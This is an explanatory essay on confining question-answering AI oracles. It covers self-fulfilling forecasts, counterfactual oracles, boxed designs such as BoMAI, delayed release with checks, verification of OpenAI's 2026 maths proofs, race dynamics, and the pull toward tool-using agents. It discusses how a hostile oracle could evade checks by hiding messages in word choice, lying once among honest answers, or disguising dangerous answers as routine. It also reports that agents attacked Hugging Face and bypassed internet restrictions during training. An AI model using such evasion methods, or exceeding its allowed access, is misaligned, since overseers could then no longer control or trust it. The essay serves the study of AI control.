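An oracle that maximises this score will announce that a run is certain, which makes one very likely, even though a forecast of 10% would have been accurate and left the bank fairly safe. It will do this even without any hostility to the bank, because it scores higher when outcomes are easy to predict and its answer can make them so. The announcement is also dishonest, since the oracle knows that the actual probability is 94.6%.

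Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem is general. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest report gets the best score when forecasts can't affect events. For every such rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point where a different report scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the highest-scoring report is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

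Weak influence reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an event has two possible outcomes, and raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the actual probability by one point. Under the quadratic rule, the best report can be off by up to five points. The researchers also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best report and the actual probabilities was 0.100, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

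If there are only two outcomes and the operators know a limit on the oracle's influence, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as they like. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. A system trained this way might be much less accurate near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits.

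Even if a rule got the oracle to report a fixed point, the oracle could still choose between a 10% and a 90% chance of a run. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore considered training methods that hold the world's reaction fixed while adjusting the forecast, then update the reaction and repeat. The investors' corrections worked the same way when they moved from 6 to 7.8 and on towards 10.5. The bank forecast would fall to 10% if the process began at 50%, and rise to 90% if it began at 70%. The oracle has no reason to favour either result, but someone must choose the starting point, and that choice could decide whether the bank survives.

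Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, proposes letting the oracle report a set of values so that it doesn't have to choose one. He objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who asks a question knows that they will read the answer. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that figure correct. Under his rule, the oracle reports the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on any part of it. He proves that such a set always exists. For simple probability questions, and under a mild assumption about how people react, a version of the rule that reports ranges gives every value from the no-information baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach. Applied to the company, the same idea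 would suggest answering "6 to 10.5".

This range tells investors more than either figure alone, but Heitzig acknowledges that set-valued forecasts are hard to elicit with a proper scoring rule. His method removes the oracle's choice only if the system follows the rule, and a system with its own goals might not.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes Scientist AI, a proposed system that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. A separate part of the system chooses among fixed points, using explicit criteria that people can audit. Training must never favour a predictor because of the effects of its predictions. Developers couldn't even choose among versions by checking whose forecasts proved most accurate after people used them, since that would favour versions that made self-fulfilling forecasts.

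Heitzig's objection matters less when people want a warning. Suppose 200 people in a town will drown next spring unless the town builds a flood wall. A counterfactual oracle predicts 200 deaths, and nobody drowns because the town responds by building the wall. An oracle whose prediction had to be right after the town reacted might have no number to report, since a forecast of 200 would lead the town to build the wall and prevent the deaths, while a forecast of zero would lead it not to build the wall, and 200 people would drown.

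### What erasures cost

The counterfactual oracle can answer only questions that an automated system can score without anyone seeing the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if people test the treatment after an erasure, so that the system has a result to compare with the answer. The quality of the answers people read depends on how well the system scores the erased answers.

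This method suits forecasts much better than designs. If a hospital asks for a new drug and an erasure happens, the automated system would have to manufacture the drug and test it on patients without telling anyone what it was. That would be more dangerous than letting a chemist read the answer. The hospital could instead ask how well each of its existing drugs will work, but then it would be limited to options people had already thought of.

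The scoring system is also a possible target, because it reads the oracle's output in exactly the cases that determine the reward. An oracle that could corrupt it with a cleverly written answer would have a strong incentive to do so. This would be hard if the scoring system accepts only a number and subtracts it from another, but it might be easier if the system has to judge an essay.

When an erasure happens, the operators have to go without an answer. If they put the same question to a second oracle and read its reply, the first oracle can anticipate this and will then predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer, which isn't what the operators wanted to know. In the company example, if the second oracle would answer 6, the first oracle's best prediction is 7.8.

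A policy of asking again until an answer gets through would be worse still. Every oracle would predict that people would eventually read an answer to the question. If the oracles all reasoned alike and gave the same answer x, then x would have to equal 4.2 + 0.6x, so they would all predict 10.5. The policy would turn the counterfactual oracles back into self-confirming ones. In the bank example, they could settle on either 10% or 90%, with the same expected score.

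Losing one answer in a hundred hardly matters for a routine profit forecast, but it is more serious for a flood warning. When the warning is lost, the operators hear nothing and have to resist asking again.

Operators could avoid this loss by posing the hypothetical question without deleting anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, allows questions that assume the AI's output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. But if that assumption contradicts the system's training data, any probability could appear valid, because the data provide no guide to an event the system considers impossible. Actually erasing some answers unread avoids this problem, because the assumed event then sometimes happens. The paper also suggests using a second copy of the system to assess whether revealing an answer would cause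 harm. A similar check could help with the counterfactual oracle, which has no reason to consider what people will do with an accurate answer.

### An operator inside the box

Some of the most useful answers, such as a good argument or a promising research plan, have no measurable outcome, so a person has to judge them. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design in which an operator is sealed in a room with the computer and can read and score its answers before the system shuts down.

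The system, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), prints text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1, and the exchange continues for a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of zero. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise its reward in the current episode only. Anything it could cause outside the room would happen after the operator left, when those rewards were already final, so it would have no reason to seek power there.

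This argument assumes that BoMAI understands its situation, which it has to learn from experience. Cohen and colleagues noticed that it could instead come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator typed. It might then trick the operator into doing something after leaving that leads someone to alter the stored number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit BoMAI's experience equally well.

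The researchers therefore made BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra units reduce a model's weight by a factor of 1,024. A model that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also follows events outside, so a small enough β should lead BoMAI to treat the outside world as unchanging until the episode ends.

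Cohen and colleagues proved two main results. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes so that it can learn from them and has to do so less and less often. And as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a model in which it can't raise its reward by influencing the outside world. The proofs rely on three main assumptions:

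- BoMAI's set of possible models includes a correct model of the real world.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the current reward needs more memory than the correct model.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to build as described, since it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. To support the assumption about memory, the researchers looked at programs on a public leaderboard for game-like tasks. Among those that performed above the median, programs for larger environments used more memory. This is weak evidence about models of a room and the world around it, and the researchers present it only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

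The safety theorem doesn't establish when the safe period begins. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible for a system that starts out ignorant, but less reassuring for one that, like today's language models, has already read much of what people have written.

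BoMAI could also threaten the operator with a disaster outside unless it received a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. But after hours with a very persuasive system, the operator would need to be sure which of his later actions counted as doing nothing.

Even if BoMAI works as designed, it has an incentive to be convincing, and it will be correct only so far as the operator can tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one. Cohen and colleagues don't consider such deception dangerous, because operators can learn from a faulty answer and try again. In a later episode, operators might ask for the best argument against a new proposal, and become better judges with each round. That works only if mistakes do little harm, which wouldn't be true for a hospital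 that made BoMAI's new drug without testing it.

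## Delaying release so that answers can be checked

Under delayed release, operators hold each answer until reviewers or tests clear it, and they discard any answer that fails. For example, a hospital could lock away a design the oracle produced until other people had tested it, to protect patients in case it was flawed. The delay changes the operators' rule for responding, since they can act only on answers that pass, whereas shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer is meant to change the oracle's incentives. How much protection a delay gives depends entirely on the checks people carry out during it.

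The checks that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed in 2012 all take time. Experts search answers for hidden messages, and operators prefer solutions that they can verify and reverse. Operators can also check a random sample of answers or compare the answers of several oracles. Five physicists whom OpenAI had asked to handle an AI-written proof argued more explicitly for a fixed delay in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They proposed that groups like theirs should hold such material for a "short, fixed period", after which they could publish it with an account of what it does and does not establish.

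### What waiting costs

A five-day check makes a three-day flood forecast useless, but a proof loses little of its value if it is released a year later. Medical answers fall in between, because a cure stays useful but patients die while reviewers study it.

Suppose an oracle designs a treatment for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year. If p is the probability that the treatment is a complete cure, delaying its release by T years results in 100,000 × p × T deaths on average. If the treatment is instead harmful, it will kill H people unless the check catches it, which happens with probability c. The check therefore saves (1 − p) × c × H lives on average. With p at 99%, H at 10 million and c at 90%, the check saves 90,000 lives on average, which justifies a delay of up to about eleven months. If the check catches only half of harmful treatments, the longest worthwhile delay is about six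 months.

If operators exempted urgent answers from the delay, a hostile oracle could make its harmful advice seem urgent. To prevent this, they would have to delay urgent answers too, and some honest warnings would be released too late to be useful.

### Expert review and reversible solutions

Hidden messages are hard for experts to find because a good code looks like ordinary writing. Suppose an answer has 50 places where either of two words would do, such as "big" or "large". The oracle's choices could carry 50 bits, more than the 33 needed to identify any living person, and no reviewer would see anything odd. Reviewers could destroy this code without finding it by rewriting the answer in their own words and releasing only the new version. But the new version would preserve the advice, which may be harmful even without a code. Reviewers also have to read the original, so they are exposed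 to any persuasion in it.

Preferring verifiable solutions helps most when a test can cover everything that matters. A program can check a railway timetable for collisions because the rules are known and the timetable only sets where the trains go. But a new drug or material may have effects that nobody thought to test. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could offer brilliant technology containing undetectable "poison pills".

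Using an oracle's answers only in ways that can be reversed limits the damage from flaws the tests miss. If a city adopts an oracle's traffic-light timings and they cause jams, it can restore the old ones the next morning, whereas genetically altered mosquitoes can't be recalled once they have spread. But reversing a decision doesn't always undo its harm. Patients may die before a hospital stops giving them a drug, and a hostile oracle could design a product whose harm appears only after millions of people have used it.

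### Checking a random sample

Operators who can't check every answer can still check some. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given time, and thoroughly testing perhaps a thousand of the answers. The operators should choose which answers to test at random after the oracle has given them, because it might recognise test questions that were mixed in beforehand.

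Suppose each answer independently has a probability ε of being wrong. The chance that 1,000 checks find no errors is (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when ε is 0.3%. If 1,000 checks find no errors, the operators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. This limit doesn't depend on the total number of answers, so 1,000 checks can support a conclusion about a million answers.

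An error rate just under 0.3% would still leave almost 3,000 wrong answers in a million. That may be acceptable if the errors are honest mistakes scattered among ordinary questions, but a hostile oracle might need to lie only once and could answer every other question truthfully.

| False answers among 10,000 | Chance that 1,000 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
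| 30 | 96% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a single decisive lie, the operators would have to check 9,500 of the 10,000 answers. They can get a good estimate of the oracle's error rate from the sample, but they learn very little about whether it is waiting to lie on one important occasion.

The risk of getting caught might still deter the oracle. Suppose the operators will permanently shut it down if they catch it lying. Let V be the value to the oracle of staying in service, G the extra value of one successful lie, and q the chance that the operators check any given answer. The oracle gains by lying if (1 − q)(V + G) is greater than V, or equivalently if G is greater than qV/(1 − q). If the operators check 10% of answers, any lie worth more than a ninth of V is worth the risk. To deter a lie worth 100 times V, they would have to check more than 99% of answers.

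This calculation assumes that the operators finish checking before anyone acts on an answer. If a lie gets the oracle released, discovering the lie a month later is too late. The operators therefore have to hold back all 10,000 answers, including the 9,000 they don't intend to check. They would do better to check every answer that could lead to something irreversible and sample the rest, although a hostile oracle would then have reason to make its dangerous answers look routine.

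*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also considers "honey-pots", such as extra computing resources that the oracle could take but has been told to leave alone. These might expose a bad system early in its development, but a superintelligent one would probably recognise the trap.

### Comparing several oracles

Operators can also put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate. A lie only works if every oracle tells it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests that this is unlikely if the oracles differ enough and don't know one another's motives. Operators should therefore tell each oracle as little as possible about the others. According to the paper, this is one of the rare cases where limiting an oracle's input should help.

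The protection depends on how many plausible lies there are. If k dishonest oracles each choose independently among m equally attractive lies, the chance that they all choose the same one is 1/mᵏ⁻¹. For three oracles and 100 lies, that is one in 10,000. But a yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so any two oracles that lie will agree. Comparison therefore works better for long answers than for the short ones that throttling allows. It also works less well if one lie stands out, since the oracles could all choose it without communicating.

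Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. If each of three oracles is independently wrong on 5% of questions, all three will be wrong on about one question in 8,000. If they learned from the same data, and it leads them all to a wrong answer on 2% of questions, all three will be wrong at least 160 times as often.

The operators must also decide what to do when the oracles disagree. If they discard all the answers, a single hostile oracle can block any project by answering differently from the others. A majority vote prevents this, but then only two of the three oracles need to agree on a lie for it to be accepted.

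*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concludes that such checks are "probably too uncertain to rely on" and that controlling the oracle's motives is more promising. That seems right for checks of whether the oracle is trustworthy, but a check that settles whether a particular answer is correct doesn't require judging the oracle.

### Why no test for harm can cover every program

Human reviewers are slow, so operators might want a program that tests answers for harm. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no such test can work in every case. Their proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop.

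Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem for all programs and inputs. Suppose a program called Halt could. Someone could then write a program that calls Halt on its own code, then runs forever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run forever. Halt would be wrong about this program, so Halt can't exist.

The program in CSER's example, which Alfonseca and colleagues call HaltHarm, extends this result to harm. It does harm only if another program, T, halts on its input I. Suppose a function Harm(R, D) always finished and correctly reported whether running program R on input D would harm people. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would then reveal whether T halts, for every T and I. Since no program can do that, Harm can't exist.

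Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control strategy that stops a program when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. They conclude that nobody can compute such a strategy for a superintelligence that can run any program.

The requirement that a checker "allows it to run otherwise" is stricter than an oracle's operators need, because they can reject any answer they can't confirm is safe, even if it is harmless. A cautious checker could reject HaltHarm as soon as it found the harmful action in the code, without working out whether T halts. It would sometimes reject a program that would have run forever without doing harm, but the operators would lose little.

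A checker can avoid clearing anything harmful by rejecting every answer, but that amounts to total boxing and makes the oracle useless. Caution therefore means losing good answers, and the theorem doesn't determine how many. The loss might be close to zero for railway timetables but could be very large for new drugs, because a reviewer who insisted on certainty would never approve one.

As Alfonseca and colleagues point out, the theorem also doesn't imply that any particular program is unpredictable. Engineers already verify restricted kinds of programs, including some that schedule trains. The researchers doubt that this could help with a superintelligence, which would need an unrestricted programming language and information about the whole world to work on problems such as epidemics and climate change. This is a good objection to verifying the oracle but a weaker one to verifying its answers,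 since a program too complicated for anyone to analyse can still produce a timetable that is easy to check.

They also say approximate methods could at best leave a small but positive error rate. As with the hospital's test for harmful designs, the rate could be much higher for answers that a hostile oracle chose to get past the checker.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics suits delayed release better than almost any other subject. A proof may take years to find, but if it is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the author. A theorem also doesn't go out of date during the delay.

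On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing mathematical work by an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), so OpenAI released more than half of them without a complete formal check.

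OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company said it had found the problems in an internal audit, so holding the papers slightly longer might have kept the errors out of the release.

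Results without a Lean proof have to wait for human reviewers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of which was formally verified. Checking all 722 manuscripts at a week each would take one specialist almost 14 years. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would in effect have delayed the release of the others.

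A successful Lean check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms and the definitions in the code, but not that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrated this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a wrong proof of it, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When a user asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, which could mislead a reader into trusting the written proof.

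Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, that OpenAI had announced in September. At one point, the written proof claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function. The Lean code needs five, so it proves a weaker bound, and by a different calculation. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

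Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the theorem about harm, this limits any procedure meant to work on every text. They still found the mismatch by comparing one paper with its code.

### True answers can still mislead

Even if every proof is correct, readers may not know how the published results were chosen. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wanted the company to also publish the problems the model had failed to solve. Without them, mathematicians can't tell how reliable the model is or which kinds of problem it tends to get wrong.

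The choice could matter more if the oracle made it. Suppose an oracle could solve all 4,000 problems but offered proofs for only 372. Its choice of which 372 could carry about 1,780 bits, even though every proof would pass a formal check. The oracle could also influence what mathematicians worked on next by withholding theorems that would lead them somewhere else, and checking the proofs it offered would not reveal this.

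A correct theorem can also be dangerous. If an oracle found a fast way to break the encryption that banks use, Lean could confirm that the method worked, which would make the method more useful to a thief. A formal check tests safety only if the formal statement describes what safety requires.

### Holding back the Yang-Mills proof

OpenAI tried a longer delay with its work on Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. On 9 September, its model produced a written proof that the theory exists in the strict mathematical sense. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, quotes the company as saying it postponed release until the Lean version was ready, which took until 16 October. OpenAI announced the result ten days later but gave the 1,147-page proof only to the committee of five physicists.

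A computer had checked each step of the Lean proof, so the committee didn't need to. In an update on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were checking whether the definitions and the formal statement were standard and matched the informal text. They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang-Mills theory. The committee then wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. The committee also found that the work didn't properly credit earlier research.

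On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported, and published about a million lines of Lean code. It withheld the written proof and said it did not claim to understand that proof fully. Five readers could easily have missed a hidden message in either document. On 25 November, 77 days after the model wrote the proof, the committee released everything it still held and marked each item as unassessed.

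*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, from the same blog, argues that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence that the official prize problem explicitly excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties. If that is correct, the committee confirmed a real theorem, but the result could still be described misleadingly.

In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the blog's author also objected to the delay itself, complaining that OpenAI's claims had stood for a month while outsiders had no way to challenge them. This is a strong objection to announcing a result while hiding the evidence, but an oracle's operators could avoid the problem by announcing nothing until the check was complete.

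Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can find mistakes. Within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to reconstruct the argument. An oracle's operators can't ask the public to check an answer that might be dangerous, because they would have to release it first.

Operators who only want to know whether a theorem is true do not need to read its proof. They can write the formal statement themselves, have a simple program check the oracle's proof, and delete the proof unread. If the program also reports at a fixed time, even a million-line proof yields only one authorised bit, "valid" or "not valid", and nobody sees any hidden message or persuasive argument in the proof. The checking program must have no flaws that the oracle could exploit, and mathematicians lose the ideas in the proof, which they often value more than the result. The method also works only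 for questions that people can state exactly, and nobody knows how to state formally that a new drug is safe for patients.

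## Why operators loosen the restrictions

Every restriction on an oracle has a drawback that its operators can see, such as delaying a cure or keeping them from reading a proof. They can't see the benefit, because the disaster a restriction prevents might never have happened. The temptation to relax restrictions also grows as the oracle improves, because each good answer makes the oracle look safer and the answers they are giving up look more valuable.

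### The race to build the first oracle

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that rivals would add to this pressure. The first group with a working oracle would gain great power, since it could ask for inventions and strategies that nobody else had. Skipping precautions might help a group get there first, so each group has an incentive to skip them.

Suppose two equally able groups are racing. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner's oracle has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If only one rushes, it wins, but its oracle has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If both rush, each again has an even chance of winning, and the risk is 20%. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and each group loses D if there is one. The table shows a group's expected payoff.

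| What the groups do | Expected result if D = 1 | Expected result if D = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.425 | 0.225 |
| It rushes and its rival is careful | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Both rush | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| It is careful and its rival rushes | −0.2 | −1 |

If a disaster would be only as bad as the prize is good, a group does better by rushing no matter what its rival does, even though both would be better off if both were careful. If a disaster would be five times as bad, a group should be careful when it expects its rival to be careful, but rush when it expects its rival to rush, because the rival's oracle would otherwise come first and the group's precautions wouldn't reduce the risk.

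So the 2012 argument is weaker if the racers believe that a disaster would hurt them badly, because they would then mainly need a way to trust each other. Regulation or liability could restrain groups that think the danger is small. With D at 1, a group that expects a careful rival gains 0.175 by rushing, so an expected fine slightly above that would keep it careful. If it expected its rival to rush, the expected fine would have to exceed 0.4. A much smaller fine would therefore work if inspectors could assure each group that the other was being careful.

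A group could have reason to hurry in the race even if it completely trusted its rival's box, because it feared what the rival would ask the oracle. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that even an oracle that worked exactly as intended "could give a decisive strategic advantage to its operator" (quoted in Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, 2016). The operator might not use that power for the common good. The power is limited because the operator would still need people to carry out the oracle's advice. Someone who asked how to seize a country would also need soldiers, unless the oracle could design machines to replace them.

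According to Gwern, Bostrom thought that oracles were easy to box and that some of their answers were easy to check. But he also thought an oracle's idea of staying inside the box might change as it learned more about the world. It might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or steer events to make the world easier to predict. These last two worries apply only if the oracle cares about its later answers. A counterfactual oracle that valued only the reward for its current answer would gain nothing from making later questions easier. This case supports Bostrom's recommendation to use boxing only as a supplement to motivation selection, because the protection comes from the oracle's goals.

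### Releasing a system on purpose

An oracle's owners might release it willingly, as the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala has pointed out, though most discussions of boxing are about whether it could break out or talk its way out. The owners could have their own reasons for releasing it, even if it didn't deceive them. A company might want to make money or keep up with a competitor. Someone who was dying might hope that an unconfined system would find a cure in time, and others might believe that it was wrong to keep a conscious machine locked up.

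The risk that someone releases an oracle grows with the number of organisations that own one. If one organisation has a 5% chance each year of releasing its oracle, its chance of doing so within five years is about 23%. With ten such organisations acting independently, the chance that at least one does so in that time is about 92%. Stronger confinement wouldn't change these figures, because the owners can release the oracles themselves.

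However, the organisations might not act independently. If one release went badly, the other nine might tighten their restrictions. A law could also require three bodies to approve any release. If each had an independent 5% chance of approving one in a given year, the risk of at least one release from the ten organisations over five years would fall to about 0.6%. But the same emergency or commercial pressure might sway all three bodies, so the real risk would probably be higher.

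Another reply is that confinement doesn't have to last. Some people who work on oracles imagine that one group will have an oracle perhaps six months before anyone else and use that time to make the world safe. This plan avoids the problem of ten owners, but it requires a lead, which gives every group a reason to race. The plan also gives one group the power that Bostrom warned about.

### Systems that act and systems that only answer

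Gwern argued that owners would eventually abandon question-answering systems. He compared "tool AIs", which only provide information for people to act on, with "agent AIs", which act on their own. He expected owners to prefer agents because they would be worth more to their users and would also become more intelligent.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a hospital spends nine hours analysing a case, and then a doctor spends an hour reviewing the result. Dropping the review would save only 10% of the time. If an oracle does the analysis in a minute, the whole process takes 61 minutes, and dropping the review would make it 61 times faster. The hospital therefore has a stronger incentive to remove the doctor as the oracle gets faster.

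The doctor may also become less useful as a check. Gwern describes chess contests in which people played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake. But a chess program has no aims beyond the game, so a person who is usually wrong to overrule it only makes the play worse. A doctor reviewing a possibly hostile oracle's answers might still be worth having if she makes several small mistakes but stops one catastrophe.

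Speed also matters much less in some fields than in others. A trading firm can lose money by waiting for a person to approve each trade. If a drug trial takes three years, a week spent reviewing the oracle's design adds about 0.6% to the schedule. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption" of agents, though he expects the pressure to remain. Regulation has so far withstood that pressure in one of his own examples. The law still requires airlines to carry pilots, although he notes that human error now causes most airline accidents and doubts that pilots make flights safer overall.

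His less familiar argument, about intelligence, is that a system that chooses what to learn from can learn much more efficiently than one limited to a fixed set of data. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest toxic dose of a drug, somewhere between 1 and 1,000 milligrams, and each test gives a clear result. If they have to choose all the doses in advance, they need about 1,000 tests to find it to the nearest milligram. If they choose each dose after seeing the last result, they can halve the range every time and need only ten.

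But the system doesn't have to run these tests itself. It could name a dose, wait for people to test it, and then name the next one. The operators would lose part of the protection they get from resetting the oracle, but they wouldn't have to let it act. Many of Gwern's other examples are actions inside a computer, such as choosing which training data to use or how long to work on a problem. The Go program AlphaGo became superhuman by playing against itself, which it could have done in a sealed room. His argument is much stronger for skills that a system can learn only by acting repeatedly in the outside world, such as controlling a robot in a busy street.

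Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can always match the best tool. An agent can choose not to act, so it does at least as well when actions don't help and may do better when they do. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting. The proof compares only performance, whereas an owner also has to consider the damage an agent might do. Drexler disagreed with the economic prediction in 2019, arguing that specialised tools would win despite the benefits of agency.

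Even an honest tool might recommend its own release. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with its controller's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else the controller owns, so the best plan could be to use the tool as an agent. Operators could forbid such plans, but they would then know they had turned down the best one.

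### What tool access changes

AI developers now also use "tool" in almost the opposite sense, for a program that a model can operate, such as a web search or a system for running code. Giving a language model tools loosens the restrictions more than letting it write longer answers. A person can still decide what to do about an answer of any length, but when a model runs code or sends a message, the effect may come before anyone reads anything, so the operators' response rule no longer protects them. The worst outcome then depends on what the tools can do. A calculator adds very little danger, while unrestricted internet access adds a great deal.

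The benefit of tools also depends on the task. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 scored 94.6% without tools on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for high-school students. Tools could have added at most 5.4 percentage points to that score. They matter little here because each problem contains everything needed to solve it. Lacking tools would hurt a model's performance much more on a question about this morning's share prices, or on a job that involved running a program and fixing its errors. Operators who want only mathematics would therefore lose little by refusing tools, but most customers want more than mathematics.

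Companies have mostly followed the path Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to turn their systems into agents because it makes business sense and users want it. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers restricting agents while promoting language models that only give advice, but it expects people to build agents anyway and warns that better planning tools would make those agents more dangerous. A ban on agents might therefore not last, but even a temporary one could give people time to improve their safeguards.

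### Tightening the restrictions in 2026

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are evidence that developers can also tighten restrictions they have loosened. Its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, went beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer, and reached the internet without permission during training in September. After the July attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their outputs.

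The September pause was wider. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model to produce outputs. The wording doesn't make clear whether training and evaluation without tools also stopped. The pause seems not to have affected ordinary customers, since NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* describes what restarted on 1 October as training and internal use. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days and that the security changes applied to research environments, which are separate from those customers use.

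OpenAI restored tool use instead of returning to systems that only answer questions. However, it barred internet access when training its most advanced models, which now work with stored copies of web pages. Exame reports that the computers still have the outside connections they need to operate, and that OpenAI accepts that future models may find other gaps. OpenAI could partly replace the benefits of internet access, but giving up tools altogether, or withdrawing them from paying customers, would be much harder.

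The pauses also complicate the race argument. In August, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed down, while its rival Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed its planned safeguards. By early September Anthropic had paused some work too, and Fortune (2026) wrote that the two companies appeared to be competing to show which cared more about safety. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may value caution after a series of accidents. But this kind of competition rewards precautions that outsiders can see, whether or not they work. tbreak quotes Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, who called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether companies' own precautions can be enough without government supervision.

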